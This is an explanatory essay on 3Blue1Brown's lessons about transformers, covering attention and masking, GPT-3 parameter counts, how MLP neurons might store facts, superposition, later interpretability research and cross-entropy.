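The next step is masking. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so one sentence serves as many examples. If "creature" could take in information from "roamed", the model could copy the token it should be predicting. The head therefore sets every score from a later token to minus infinity, and softmax turns these into 0. In the eight-word sentence, this removes 28 of the 64 scores.

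Softmax then makes the remaining scores for each query add up to 1. Sanderson calls the finished grid the attention pattern. A third matrix, $W_V$, has meanwhile turned each embedding into a value, which is the change that this token would make to another if it were relevant. The head multiplies the values by the weights, adds them up and adds the result to the embedding of "creature". *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper in which researchers at Google introduced the transformer, put the procedure in one line:

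$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key. The formula leaves out the mask. Chapter 6 writes the vectors as columns, so the grid is transposed and softmax runs down each column instead of along each row. This may confuse a viewer who moves on to the paper.

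Chapter 6 has no numerical example, but one can be built with just two dimensions. This example uses (1, 2) as the query of "creature" and omits the opening "A".

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by √2 | After masking | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluffy | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.66 | (1, 0) |
| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.32 | (0, 1) |
| creature | (1, −1) | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.02 | (1, 1) |
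| roamed | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | −∞ | 0 | (−2, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is 0.66 × (1, 0) + 0.32 × (0, 1) + 0.02 × (1, 1) = (0.68, 0.34). If the embedding of "creature" was (3, 1), adding this sum changes it to (3.68, 1.34). Without the mask, "roamed" would have received about 14 per cent of the weight.

Because the weights add up to 1, the head computes an average, which is easy to miss in the animation. A second adjective takes weight from the first, so "fluffy" changes "creature" less in "fluffy blue creature" than it would in "fluffy creature".

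In the written lesson, Sanderson and Sun write that "fluffy" attends to "creature", which will mislead readers who go on to other sources. In the usual terminology, "creature" attends to "fluffy", because the token whose vector changes attends to the tokens that supply the information. The Rose-Hulman example follows the usual convention.

### Ninety-six heads in ninety-six layers

Adjectives are only one kind of context. "Harry" means something different near "wizard" than near "Queen" and "Sussex", and "they crashed the" before "car" changes what sort of car is meant. GPT-3 therefore has 96 heads in each attention block, each with its own matrices, and adds all their proposed changes to the embedding. Across its 96 layers, it has 9,216 heads.

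As described so far, the value matrix takes in 12,288 numbers and gives out 12,288, so it would need 150,994,944 parameters, 96 times as many as the query matrix. Across all the heads, the value matrices alone would have about 1.4 trillion parameters, eight times the size of GPT-3. The model instead uses two smaller matrices, one that reduces the embedding to 128 numbers and one that expands the result back to 12,288. Sanderson calls them "value down" and "value up", which he says are his own names. As a result of this design, a head can change an embedding in at most 128 independent directions.

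| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 12,288 × 128 | 1,572,864 |
| One head | 4 matrices | 6,291,456 |
| One attention block | 96 heads | 603,979,776 |
| All attention blocks | 96 layers | 57,982,058,496 |

Just under 58 billion is about a third of the model. Most of the rest is in the MLP blocks.

Papers and programs arrange the last step differently. As *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) sets out, the standard method joins the outputs of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix $W^O$. If one cuts that matrix into 96 strips, one per head, the two descriptions turn out to be the same:

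$$\text{Concat}(\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_{96})\,W^O = \mathbf{h}_1W^O_1 + \dots + \mathbf{h}_{96}W^O_{96}$$

Each strip is one head's "value up" matrix. Sanderson's grouping makes each head's contribution clearer. One Hacker News commenter found it much more intuitive, but another, who knew the usual code, found it the only confusing part of the lesson. Sanderson doesn't use the grouping consistently. In chapter 5 he says that GPT-3's parameters form just under 28,000 matrices, which is right if each layer has one output matrix, for a total of 27,938. A separate "value up" matrix for every head would bring the total to about 37,000.

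### What has changed since GPT-3

Companies now rarely publish the design of their leading models, so most of what outsiders know comes from models whose parameters anyone can download. Those models still have largely the same structure as GPT-3. They turn tokens into vectors, alternate attention with MLP blocks and end with softmax, so someone who has followed a sentence through GPT-3 would recognise nearly every part. The speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair recommended learning even GPT-2, from 2019, for the same reason.

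Much of the change has been in attention, because it takes so much computation and memory. The grid has one entry for every pair of tokens, so at GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens each head has about 4.2 million entries. Some current models accept a million tokens, which would mean a trillion entries per head. Sanderson mentions this quadratic growth as an obstacle but doesn't explain the remedies. One of them, FlashAttention, computes the result in pieces and never stores the complete grid, although the number of calculations still grows with the square of the number of tokens.

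*How Transformer LLMs Work*, a short online course by Alammar and Grootendorst, covers several others, including the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This works because masking prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the stored keys and values stay valid. Sanderson and Sun say that masking matters less once the model is running as a chatbot, which understates its importance.

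The cache takes up a lot of memory. For GPT-3, it would hold 2 × 12,288 × 96 numbers per token, which is nearly 5 megabytes at two bytes per number, or almost 10 gigabytes for a full context. Multi-query attention shrinks the cache by giving all the heads in a layer the same keys and values. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by sharing keys and values within groups of heads. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 128 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens.

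Outside attention, the most important design change is probably the mixture of experts. Each layer has many MLP blocks instead of one, and each token passes through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. A total parameter count, like GPT-3's 175 billion, therefore no longer shows how much computation each token takes. Developers have also added long stages of further training, and many models now write out long reasoning before they answer.

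### How practitioners received the two chapters

Reactions were mostly enthusiastic, and Willison's praise for chapter 6 was typical. One person in the Hacker News thread wrote, "I finally understand this!" A blogger was glad of the lesson but noted that it had arrived 488 days after ChatGPT, and took the delay as a sign that society was finding it hard to adjust to the technology (New Savanna's *But what is a GPT?* (2024)).

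The main technical complaint was that Sanderson said too little about position. Attention compares vectors using dot products, which are the same wherever the two words stand in the sentence, so GPT-3 adds to each embedding a trained vector for its position, of which there are 2,048. Sanderson says that the embeddings contain the position and promises more on the subject, but one commenter, who had found this the most puzzling part of transformers, felt that he skipped over it. The omission matters for his own example, since a query about adjectives directly in front of a noun makes no sense without positions. Another viewer was grateful for the omission, having got stuck on this point in a different video and been unable to go on.

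auraham (2025) posted a link on Hacker News to *The Illustrated Transformer*, an older written guide by Jay Alammar. In the discussion, one person reported watching all of Sanderson's videos and his talk at TNG without understanding queries and keys. Some replies blamed the terminology, because "query" suggests a search when the model only multiplies matrices. One commenter considered it harmful to teach the names as anything more than a historical convention.

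Another recommended thinking of attention as kernel smoothing, a much older statistical method that estimates a quantity at one point by averaging the measurements around it, with more weight for the closer ones. The comparison is mathematically sound. For a query $\mathbf{q}$, the output of a head is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}}\,\mathbf{v}_j}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

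which is a weighted average of the values $\mathbf{v}_j$, with the exponential as the measure of closeness. For a statistician this may be the better explanation. For most viewers a noun that asks about adjectives is easier to remember, and it does no harm as long as they remember that Sanderson made it up.

The longest argument in the 2024 thread was about why transformers work. One participant held that they are mainly a hardware innovation, a way to fit word statistics on graphics chips. Others replied that a poorly chosen design would fail with any amount of computing power. Sanderson is closer to the first view. He ends chapter 6 by saying that a big part of attention's success is that it runs so well in parallel, because scale alone has brought large improvements. *Attention Is All You Need* provides early support for this. It uses dot products instead of the main alternative, a small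 neural network that computes each score, because dot products were much faster in practice.

### Invented heads and real ones

The arithmetic in the two chapters is almost entirely reliable. The matrix sizes, the order of the steps and the formulas match GPT-3's exactly or very closely. Sanderson openly skips the normalisation between blocks, and he treats tokens as whole words for convenience. He doesn't mention that GPT-3 restricts attention to nearby tokens in some of its layers, so not every head has the full triangle of scores that he draws. His passing remark that DALL-E and Midjourney are based on transformers is too simple, because in the 2022 version of DALL-E, transformers processed the text but a different kind of network generated the image.

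The adjective head, by contrast, is invented. Sanderson calls the example "made up", says that the true behaviour of a head is much harder to parse, and answers "Who knows" when he asks what the query matrix does with words that aren't nouns. These warnings are clear, but the animation shows the invented pattern in the same style as the real matrix sizes, with large dots exactly where the adjectives meet their noun, and viewers probably remember the dots better than the caveat. He could have shown a real pattern beside it, since PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) had already presented a tool that draws attention heads with their actual weights.

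Researchers had also studied real heads for years by then, and some resemble Sanderson's example. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues examined the 144 heads of BERT, a language model from Google. One of them connected words such as "the" to the right noun 94 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it on grammar. In that head "the" attended to the noun after it, so the information went in the opposite direction from Sanderson's example. BERT can do this because it lacks the mask that prevents words in GPT-3 from attending to later ones.

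Other heads do things unrelated to grammar. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue repetitions. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" comes up again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to the word that followed the first one and makes "Dursley" more likely. This works for any repeated sequence, including random ones. It takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to add information about the previous token to each token's vector, which the later head then matches against the current token. A single head, like the one in chapter 6, couldn't do this.

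Some heads appear to do very little most of the time. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that many heads in large language models put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. They traced this to softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. The weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible from every position. In Sanderson's example, the same would apply to "roamed", which has no adjective to attend to.

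Heads also work in groups, which makes them hard to describe one at a time. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Other heads work against the right answer, and backup heads take over when researchers switch off the main ones. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as playing a part in completing this kind of sentence.

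## Chapter 7: how a model might store a fact

Most of GPT-3's parameters are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks rather than in attention. These blocks are the subject of chapter 7, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024). Each is a small network much like the digit-recognition network in the 2017 videos, and applies a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and then another matrix. The calculation is easier to follow than attention because the tokens' vectors don't interact, but it is much harder to say what it achieves. A common guess is that the blocks store facts, and Sanderson shows how one of them could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

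### One neuron for Michael Jordan

The example assumes that three directions in the embedding space stand for the first name Michael ($\mathbf{M}$), the last name Jordan ($\mathbf{J}$) and basketball ($\mathbf{B}$). It also assumes that all three vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, and that the dot product of a token's vector with $\mathbf{M}$ is 1 if the vector represents somebody called Michael, and 0 or less if it doesn't. Since "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, an earlier attention block must already have added the first name to the vector at "Jordan".

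The block multiplies this vector, $\mathbf{E}$, by a matrix with 49,152 rows. Sanderson supposes that training has made the first row equal to $\mathbf{M}+\mathbf{J}$. The first number to come out is then

$$(\mathbf{M}+\mathbf{J})\cdot\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{M}\cdot\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{J}\cdot\mathbf{E} = 1 + 1 = 2$$

The block adds a bias of −1, giving 1, and applies ReLU, which does not change positive numbers. The result is the activation of one neuron. The other matrix has a column for each neuron. The block multiplies each column by its neuron's activation and adds the results. If the first column is $\mathbf{B}$, the direction for basketball, the sum includes $1 \times \mathbf{B}$. The block adds this sum to the original vector, and the resulting vector represents Michael, Jordan and basketball.

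| Name | Dot product | After the bias | After ReLU | Added to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | basketball |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Serena Williams | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

Without the bias and ReLU, the block would add half as much basketball to the vector for the swimmer Michael Phelps as to Jordan's. The bias alone would fix that, but Serena Williams would then have an activation of −1, and the block would subtract basketball from her vector and from the vector of every comma and preposition in the text. ReLU prevents this by turning the −1 into 0. With both steps, the neuron works as an AND gate, active only if both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. Its column could also include other things that go with Jordan, such as the Chicago Bulls or the number 23.

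Small errors do little harm. Suppose $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{J}$ are 87 degrees apart instead of 90, so their dot product is 0.05. Phelps then scores 1.05, and the block adds a twentieth of the basketball direction to his vector. Lowering the bias to −1.1 prevents this, and Jordan, who now scores 2.1, still has an activation of 1.

Sanderson mentions that GPT-3 uses a smoother function called GELU instead of ReLU. GELU would give Williams an activation of about −0.16. In many newer models, each neuron has two rows and multiplies their results together, after passing one through a smooth function similar to ReLU. If one row is $\mathbf{M}$ and the other $\mathbf{J}$, the product is about 0.73 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Phelps, without any bias. The product can also be strongly negative, so researchers who study these models often describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

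### Two thirds of GPT-3

Each of the two matrices in a block has 49,152 × 12,288 = 603,979,776 parameters, exactly as many as a whole attention block. With 96 MLP blocks, this completes the count that Sanderson began in chapter 5:

| Part of GPT-3 | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | 1,235,116,032 | 0.7% |
| Attention blocks | 57,982,058,496 | 33.1% |
| MLP blocks | 115,964,116,992 | 66.2% |
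| Total | 175,181,291,520 | 100% |

The count leaves out the biases, including about 6 million in the MLP blocks, and about 4.7 million normalisation parameters. The lesson gives 49,000 for normalisation, which is the number in a single layer. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons. If each stored one fact about one person, as in the example, the model would quickly run out of neurons.

### The search for the real mechanism

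Sanderson took the example from work that researchers at Google DeepMind posted in December 2023. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how the model gets from a name to a sport.

Much of Sanderson's outline matches what the researchers found. For two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the last name. Five MLP blocks near the start of the model then process the combined vector. A simple linear classifier can then read the sport from it, so the sport has something like its own direction. The researchers could switch off most of the other early parts without much effect. In later layers, attention heads at the word "of" take the sport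 from the athlete's name and pass it to the output, a step that chapter 7 leaves out. Some of these heads fetch the sport even when the prompt is about something else.

The neurons that contribute the sport do not combine the two names entirely by themselves, as they would if single neurons worked as AND gates. The researchers compared each neuron's response to a full name with its responses when they changed one half of it, as in "Keith Jordan" or "Michael Smith". The neurons closest to the output already responded clearly more strongly to the right combination before their own nonlinear step, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining. The team also found evidence against the idea that the first few blocks turn each name into an arbitrary code that later blocks look up. The classifier should not be able to read the sport from such a code, but its accuracy rose throughout those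 blocks.

After six or seven person-months, the researchers had more or less given up on explaining the neurons. In hindsight this didn't surprise them, because memorising offers so little structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you remember that George Brett played baseball. Training only has to find numbers that give the right answers, and there are probably many sets of such numbers that no person could make sense of. The researchers recommended treating these blocks as a large lookup table and studying what comes out of it. One of them later called the results "fairly negative" and a reason to doubt that anyone could reverse-engineer a whole model, but joked that being discussed in a 3Blue1Brown video was the most important kind of impact. The team also acknowledged that the test's 1,500 facts were far too few to pin down what each of the roughly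 50,000 neurons in the five blocks does.

Sanderson tells viewers that the results were partial and that nobody fully understood the mechanism, but leaves out that the team had looked for something close to his AND gate and ruled it out as the whole explanation.

### Memorising names with very few neurons

In 2026 two researchers tried the same problem on a much smaller scale. Their networks received a first name and a last name and had to tell whether the pair belonged to one of eight famous athletes. The researchers first designed a network of six neurons by hand. Each neuron is an AND gate with a bias of −1, like Sanderson's, but it covers four athletes at once. Each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates three, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, which is below the network's threshold of 2.5. The network never makes a mistake, even though no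 neuron stands for any one athlete. Larger networks of this kind need fewer neurons per person, and 12 neurons are enough for 64 people.

Then they trained a network of the same size to see whether it would learn this solution. Some neurons voted as planned, but others worked in pairs, using a method the researchers hadn't thought of. Each first name gets a number and the matching last name gets its negative, for instance +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. The two numbers add up to 0 for a real athlete and to something else for a false pair like Peyton Ruth. Two neurons can check any number of names this way.

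The trick only works if no two athletes share a first or last name. If Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan were all on the list, Michael and Alexis would need the same number, and the network would also accept "Alexis Phelps". The sum also doesn't identify the athlete, so a language model couldn't rely on it to name the sport. But even for eight names, training produced a mix of two methods, one of which nobody had predicted. This makes the failure with Pythia easier to understand.

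Mathematicians can show that many AND gates can, in principle, share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives a design for a single MLP layer that approximately computes the AND of every pair of features in a set, with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. It is less certain whether training finds such designs. One small network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this result largely to noise that mixed the inputs. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), other researchers have since got a network to compute in superposition by switching to an error measure that penalizes large mistakes more heavily.

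A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion that found GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. In Sanderson's example, storing and recalling are the same event, in which the neuron becomes active and "basketball" appears.

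### Superposition

Sanderson says near the end of the lesson that real models probably don't store facts in single neurons, and gives superposition as a possible reason. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can all be perpendicular to one another. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, GPT-3's vectors could represent only 12,288 concepts. Superposition means using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, perhaps between 85 and 95 degrees apart, which causes a little interference between concepts. This adds almost no directions in three dimensions, but a great many in thousands of dimensions.

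Sanderson bases this on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It shows that any $N$ points can move into a space of $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, with the distances between them changing by no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. If the points are the tips of $N$ perpendicular arrows, keeping the distances nearly the same also keeps the angles close to 90 degrees. Since the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the number of nearly perpendicular arrows can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

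A rougher argument gives actual numbers. The chance that two random directions have a cosine larger than $\varepsilon$, positive or negative, is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. One can therefore draw a large number of random directions, throw out one from each pair that is too close, and be sure that some draw leaves at least

$$N = \tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For angles between 85 and 95 degrees, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.087. With GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ directions. Nick Yoder, a viewer who wrote to Sanderson about the video, estimated that there are well over 40 billion, and probably more than 10¹⁷.

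From this, Sanderson suggests that a space with ten times as many dimensions can hold far more than ten times as many independent ideas, and that this might explain why models improve so much with size. The geometry is right, but it isn't a sufficient explanation, because a direction for basketball is of little use unless the parameters also link it to the right people. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters hold about 2.8 trillion bits, so they can't store more than about 2.8 trillion independent yes-or-no facts, however many directions there are. That limit grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not exponentially.

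A vector usually represents several concepts at once, and these can interfere with each other. With directions 85 degrees apart, twelve other active concepts could in the worst case add up to a false signal as strong as a real one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, its dot product with the vector is positive and the other two are negative, so ReLU recovers it perfectly. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, as if none were active. According to research the paper surveys, the number of dimensions a simple linear readout needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible features, but with roughly the square of the number active at once. A model can therefore represent a vast number of concepts as long as it needs only a few of them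 for any one token.

### The mistake in the demonstration

To convince viewers, Sanderson wrote a short program that started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and repeatedly adjusted them to make them more nearly perpendicular. The video shows the final angles all apparently between 89 and 91 degrees, which is impossible for that many vectors in 100 dimensions. In a correction now on the lesson page, he explains that some pairs had dot products near 1 or −1, at the far edges of the plot where nobody noticed them. His cost function had barely penalized such pairs.

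A result known as the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues set out, shows how far off the plot was. For $d$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{9{,}900}{100\times 9{,}999}} \approx 0.0995$$

If we treat the vectors as lines and ignore which way they point, some pair must be at most 84.3 degrees apart. In 100 dimensions, at most 103 vectors can have every angle between 89 and 91 degrees, and at most 412 can have every angle between 85 and 95 degrees.

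The same mathematics requires the squared cosines of 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions to average at least 0.0099. For random vectors they average 0.01, so the program had almost no room to lower the average when it started. It could bring most pairs closer to 90 degrees only by pushing other pairs close to 0 or 180. For the main peak to be as narrow as the video shows, at least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs had to lie outside it. Sanderson writes of "a few pairs", and 1 per cent does look like very little on a plot. The program most likely found about 100 perpendicular lines and placed about 100 vectors along each, the opposite of what the demonstration was supposed to show.

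The correction mistakenly gives the number of vectors that can't fit as 100,000, when the program used 10,000. It also includes Yoder's estimate that a range as narrow as 89 to 91 degrees only becomes interesting above 250,000 dimensions. The formula for random directions guarantees more directions than dimensions from a somewhat lower threshold, about 84,000 dimensions, but GPT-3 is far below both figures. The main point still holds for GPT-3, because 85 degrees is close enough to perpendicular to be useful.

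### Do single neurons mean anything?

According to the lesson, individual neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan". Most researchers in 2024 would have agreed. They call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

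A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose it has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detected a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an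 MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). He believes that neurons grow by branching out from one job into related ones. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, as Cammarata himself says. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

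Part of the argument now has firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage or a random one. They still found some neurons that were polysemantic by any standard. A study of 23 open models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), confirmed that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. The number they need still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining a single prediction could take a very long list of them.

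*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest to testing the lesson's example. Earlier studies mostly asked what makes a neuron active, which in Sanderson's picture depends on its row. Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, looked at what the neuron adds to the vector, which depends on its column. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John the Evangelist, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

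They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. So the lesson is right that a model is unlikely to have a neuron for Michael Jordan, and the DeepMind researchers were right that facts are spread out. But the lesson's broader claim looks much weaker than it did in 2024. A neuron can have one clear function, such as adding "John", and contribute to many facts by performing it. How far this applies to GPT-3 is uncertain, because most of the new evidence comes from recent models with a different kind of neuron.

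In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson, also at Anthropic, still assumed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. They also point out a problem that would remain even if each neuron represented only one feature. All parts of a model pass information through the same limited number of dimensions, so its weights can strongly connect two features that are unrelated and never occur together.

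### What became of sparse autoencoders

Sanderson recommends that viewers who want to go further look up sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers, many of whom work on AI safety, use to separate superimposed features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text from Stanford, explains that the autoencoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them 0, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers hope that each entry in the list stands for one feature, so that "basketball" would have its own entry even if no single neuron stood for it.

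That hope peaked shortly before the lesson. After Anthropic's first large results in 2023, Anthropic researcher Chris Olah said that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem", a remark quoted in *what are polysemantic neurons*. The DeepMind researchers who had studied the athletes were more doubtful about their own case. They expected a sparse autoencoder to find features for "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball", but not to explain how the weights map the names to the sport.

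Since then the method has lost much of its standing. It can split one feature into several, and different training runs can produce different features. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on breaking models into understandable components and now gives more weight to problems with current models.

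Neurons have also become a serious competitor to sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that explanations in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those in terms of sparse autoencoders. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues still list uses for sparse autoencoders in detecting concepts and steering models. The vectors that pass between blocks also have no neurons, so researchers still need some way to find the directions in them. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects different parts of a model to need different tools. He counts the MLP blocks, where the DeepMind team gave up in 2023, among the more tractable parts.

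## How training is explained, and the missing lesson on human feedback

Chapter 7 ended with a plan for the next lesson, on training. The 2017 chapters had already covered backpropagation, so Sanderson and Sun listed the remaining topics: the cost function for language models, fine-tuning with human feedback (RLHF), and scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it learns from.

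Of these, only the cost function has since been covered in a lesson, in the compression videos released nearly two years later. On the channel's website, the lesson after chapter 7 is now *But what is Cross-Entropy?*, where Sanderson directs readers to the guest video about AI images. In early December 2026, the site had no lesson on RLHF or scaling laws.

For anyone interested in AI risk, the lack of a lesson on RLHF matters more than the lack of one on scaling laws. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge, and scaling laws describe how pre-training improves with size. RLHF is one of the main ways developers try to control what the model does with that knowledge.

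### From compression to cross-entropy

People asked how few bits, or zeros and ones, it takes to store a text long before language models existed, and the compression videos start from that question. Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950* retells an episode from the first video. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, needed a good predictor of English, so he took a book and had his wife Betty guess each next letter. He estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character. A code that uses the same number of bits for each of the 26 letters and the space needs almost five per character, so about four fifths of those bits are redundant.

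Prediction helps because a good code gives short codewords to likely symbols. If a text contains only the letters A, B and C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, we can write A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the codewords can follow one another without gaps. The text ABAC becomes 010011, which is six bits, or 1.5 bits per letter.

In general, the ideal length for a symbol with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Averaging this over all the symbols gives the entropy:

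$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i} = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 = 1.5$$

Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of its source. Sanderson wanted viewers of the first video to rediscover the main idea behind that theorem.

In the second video, Sanderson derives cross-entropy from compression before he turns to machine learning. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The best code for those probabilities gives the single-digit codeword to C, so that A is 10, B is 11 and C is 0. ABAC is now 1011100, with seven bits instead of six. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the believed ones, the average length is the cross-entropy:

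$$H(p,q) = \sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i} = \tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 = 1.75$$

The wrong belief adds a quarter of a bit per letter. This difference between cross-entropy and entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$. It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. RLHF also uses KL divergence, but for a different purpose.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token in a piece of English, but training doesn't need them. Tokens occur in the text with roughly the right frequencies, so a program can average $\log_2(1/q)$ over them. This average is also almost exactly the number of bits per token that the text would take up if compressed using the model's predictions. In this sense prediction and compression are the same task, which is the mathematical content of the slogan "compression is intelligence". But the slogan leaves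 out the size of the model, which is also needed to unpack the file. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes.

### What the cost function rewards

The loss for a single prediction depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,000 gives about ten. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The squared differences used in the 2017 lessons would give a set of probabilities a loss of at most 2.

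Cross-entropy also works well with softmax. Programs usually compute it with natural logarithms, which changes the unit from bits to nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The derivative of the cost with respect to the score $z_i$ of a token is then simply

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Take the three tokens from the softmax example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third token comes next, the derivatives are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. A step downhill lowers the first two scores and raises the third, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong. In the 2017 network, the slope of the sigmoid was an extra factor in this product, and it was close to zero for a neuron that was confidently wrong. Here it cancels out.

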